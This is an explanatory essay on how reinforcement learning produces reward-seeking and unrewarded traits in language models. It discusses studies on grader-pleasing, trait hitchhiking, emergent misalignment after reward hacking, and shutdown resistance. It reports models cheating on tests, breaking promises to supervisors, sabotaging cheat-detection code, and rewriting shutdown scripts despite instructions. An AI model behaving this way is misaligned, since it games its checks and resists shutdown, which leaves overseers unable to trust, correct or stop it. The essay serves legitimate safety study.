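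Researchers can separate the two motives in the game by moving the coin. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, did something similar with language models by changing what a model believed its grader wanted. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks, according to which the grader preferred one style of Python code and the model's developers preferred another. A second copy read the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

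grader gap = (use of a style when the grader prefers it and developers don't) − (use of that style when developers prefer it and the grader doesn't)

If the first copy used the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that sided with its developers would have a negative gap. Without the opposing preference, a model might adopt the grader's style because it assumed that users liked it too, or simply because it had read so much about it.

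Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more. When the researchers set users, developers and an invented EU regulation against each other, the gaps between them stayed small and changed much less, so the models had not simply become more obedient to authority in general.

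The effect extended to honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not complete its task without that tool. The late version's belief about whether the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task strongly affected whether it kept its promise. This belief had much less effect on the early version.

To check the measurement, Højmark and colleagues used models whose tendencies they already knew. A version of gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat for reward had an average gap of 86 points on one style, compared with 33 for the original. Højmark's team also trained three copies, one each to please users, developers and the grader. In a test with short programs, each copy's gaps favoured the party it had been trained to please.

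This is a much better test than the bluebird studies, because a model that didn't care about its grader would have given a different result. But it can't separate some of the motives Mallen and Shlegeris describe, such as those of a pure reward-seeker and a schemer, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other goal.

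The trend isn't universal either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. If Olmo's training was shorter or less varied than o3's, the toy model might explain the difference, but nobody has tested that. For now, a forecaster who knows only that a model went through reinforcement learning can't safely conclude that it seeks reward.

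### Traits that rise with reward

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen traits that earn no reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that the Price equation describes how this happens. The population is the set of responses a model might give, and a response's fitness is the factor by which a training step multiplies its probability. If each response's trait value stays fixed, the change in the average trait value is the covariance between fitness and the trait.

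Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct and that flattery appears in 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. A training step makes every correct answer 10% more likely and every wrong answer 10% less likely. The share of answers containing flattery rises from 60% to 62%, although the grader checked only for correctness.

Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the model earned reward only for correct answers. They varied how often the suggestion was right during training, then tested the model on questions with wrong suggestions. The model followed almost every wrong suggestion when the training suggestions had been right at least half the time, but hardly any when they had been right 10% or 25% of the time.

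The researchers are right that this trait arose without the reward targeting it, but that doesn't make it a byproduct in Sober's sense. With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time beats a random guess, so following it earned the model more reward. A suggestion that is right a quarter of the time is no better than guessing, and the model did not learn to follow those. Training therefore seems to have selected for following suggestions, which caused trouble only when the suggestions stopped being reliable, as with the turtles and the street lamps.

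Soubki and colleagues' simpler simulation contains a genuine byproduct. They gave each possible action a hidden quality, which determined its reward, and a trait that had no effect on reward but was more common among high-quality actions. The trait spread, but it declined when they made it more common among low-quality actions. As in biology, the equation cannot be used to forecast later changes, because the covariance can change as the model learns.

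### Misalignment after rewarded cheating

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, reports a more alarming candidate for a byproduct. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where that cheating worked. One trick made a program exit early so that the test software counted it as a success. At about the time the model learned to cheat, it began to behave badly in ways that earned no reward. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and, in 12% of trials, tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating.

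The best evidence that the wider misbehaviour was a byproduct is that the researchers could separate it from the cheating. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated as much as before, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Selection favoured the same behaviour in both cases, so the cheating alone can't explain the wider misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that in human writing, people who break rules they accept as binding tend to do other bad things, and the model learned this association in pretraining. The link between cheating and sabotage is therefore more like the link between the colours of two butterfly eyespots, which depends on how they develop, than like antagonism in T cells, which follows from the mathematics.

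Such a link need not always appear, and later attempts to reproduce the effect found it weakly or not at all. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (June 2026), one of these attempts, found that models learned to cheat without becoming severely misaligned. Anthropic's model was trained on text about cheating before it could cheat, which may have affected what it came to associate with cheating. Even in the original study, ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation while it continued to misbehave in some coding work, so testing it only as a chatbot would have missed the problem.

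### Shutdown resistance

Resistance to being switched off is the behaviour that looks most like a survival drive. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models a series of simple maths problems. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the models learned partway through that asking for another problem would run a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems, for example by rewriting the script. Several models resisted, up to 97% of the time in some conditions, and sometimes despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown.

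One adaptive explanation of this result is that training selected for self-preservation, because it rewards models for finishing tasks and a model that has been switched off can't finish any. This explanation assumes, without evidence, that at least some of these models faced a shutdown during training. If none did, avoiding shutdown never earned a reward, and training could not have selected for it. The explanation can also be made to fit any result. If a model lets itself be shut down, someone can say that selection taught it to hide its drive until resistance had a better chance of working.

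Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind looked for a simpler explanation of the resistance to shutdown in July 2025. The models had instructions both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more. In its written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the shutdown as an obstacle to the assignment, not as a threat to itself. The resistance disappeared when they made it clear that allowing the shutdown took priority.

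Their reanalysis offered confusion about priorities as an alternative explanation for Palisade's results, much as Gould and Lewontin had suggested habituation to explain the bluebirds' behavior. Unlike Gould and Lewontin, they also tested their explanation. But it doesn't account for everything. Schlatter and colleagues later tested more models and wordings and found that clearer instructions usually reduced resistance but did not always eliminate it. Models were also less likely to obey when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally carry the most authority. One would not expect that if the models were only confused about priorities. Wording that evoked self-preservation also affected how often models resisted.

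*Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates three claims that people tend to conflate: that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems probably will too unless people intervene, and that some will do so when the result would be an existential catastrophe. Palisade's results bear mainly on the first. The paper adds that most of the results for twelve of the models could be read as evidence against widespread resistance. A model that resists when both the shutdown request and the reasons for it are clear would be more worrying.

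At least four explanations of the remaining resistance are possible, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Where resistance comes from | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | Getting around interruptions earned reward in training | Resistance grows during that training, but not in a copy that trained without interruptions |
| Byproduct | Training rewarded something else, such as persistence, and resistance came with it | Resistance rises and falls with the other trait, even if no shutdown ever occurred in training |
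| Imitation | Human writing is full of people, and fictional robots, that fear death | Resistance appears before reinforcement learning and depends on wording that recalls such writing |
| Reasoning from a goal | The model works out that it can't finish if it is switched off | Resistance stops if the task is done or another system will finish it |

The existing results fit more than one row. The effect of self-preservation wording suggests imitation, while Gemini's reasoning about its assignment suggests either a persistent habit of finishing tasks or instrumental convergence on a very small scale. More than one explanation can also be true at once. A model might get the idea of resisting from fiction, and training might then strengthen it because persistence earned reward.

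Researchers could separate these explanations with fairly simple changes to Palisade's test. They could tell a model that another copy will answer the remaining problems. This should remove resistance that comes from reasoning about the goal, but not resistance that comes from habit or imitation. They could also run the test on versions saved before and during reinforcement learning, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, and on copies trained with and without interruptions.

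None of these explanations makes resistance harmless. A model that disables its off switch to finish maths problems is as hard to shut down as one that does so because it fears death. The sabotage in Anthropic's experiment would have damaged real safety research whether or not training had selected for it. The explanation matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If training selected for resistance, developers can stop rewarding it. If resistance is a byproduct, they may be able to break its link to the rewarded behaviour, as Anthropic did by telling its model that cheating was acceptable. If it comes from reasoning about a goal, the goal has to include allowing the shutdown. Developers could also penalise resistance whenever it appears, whatever the cause, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeker may learn from such training only what its grader rewards.
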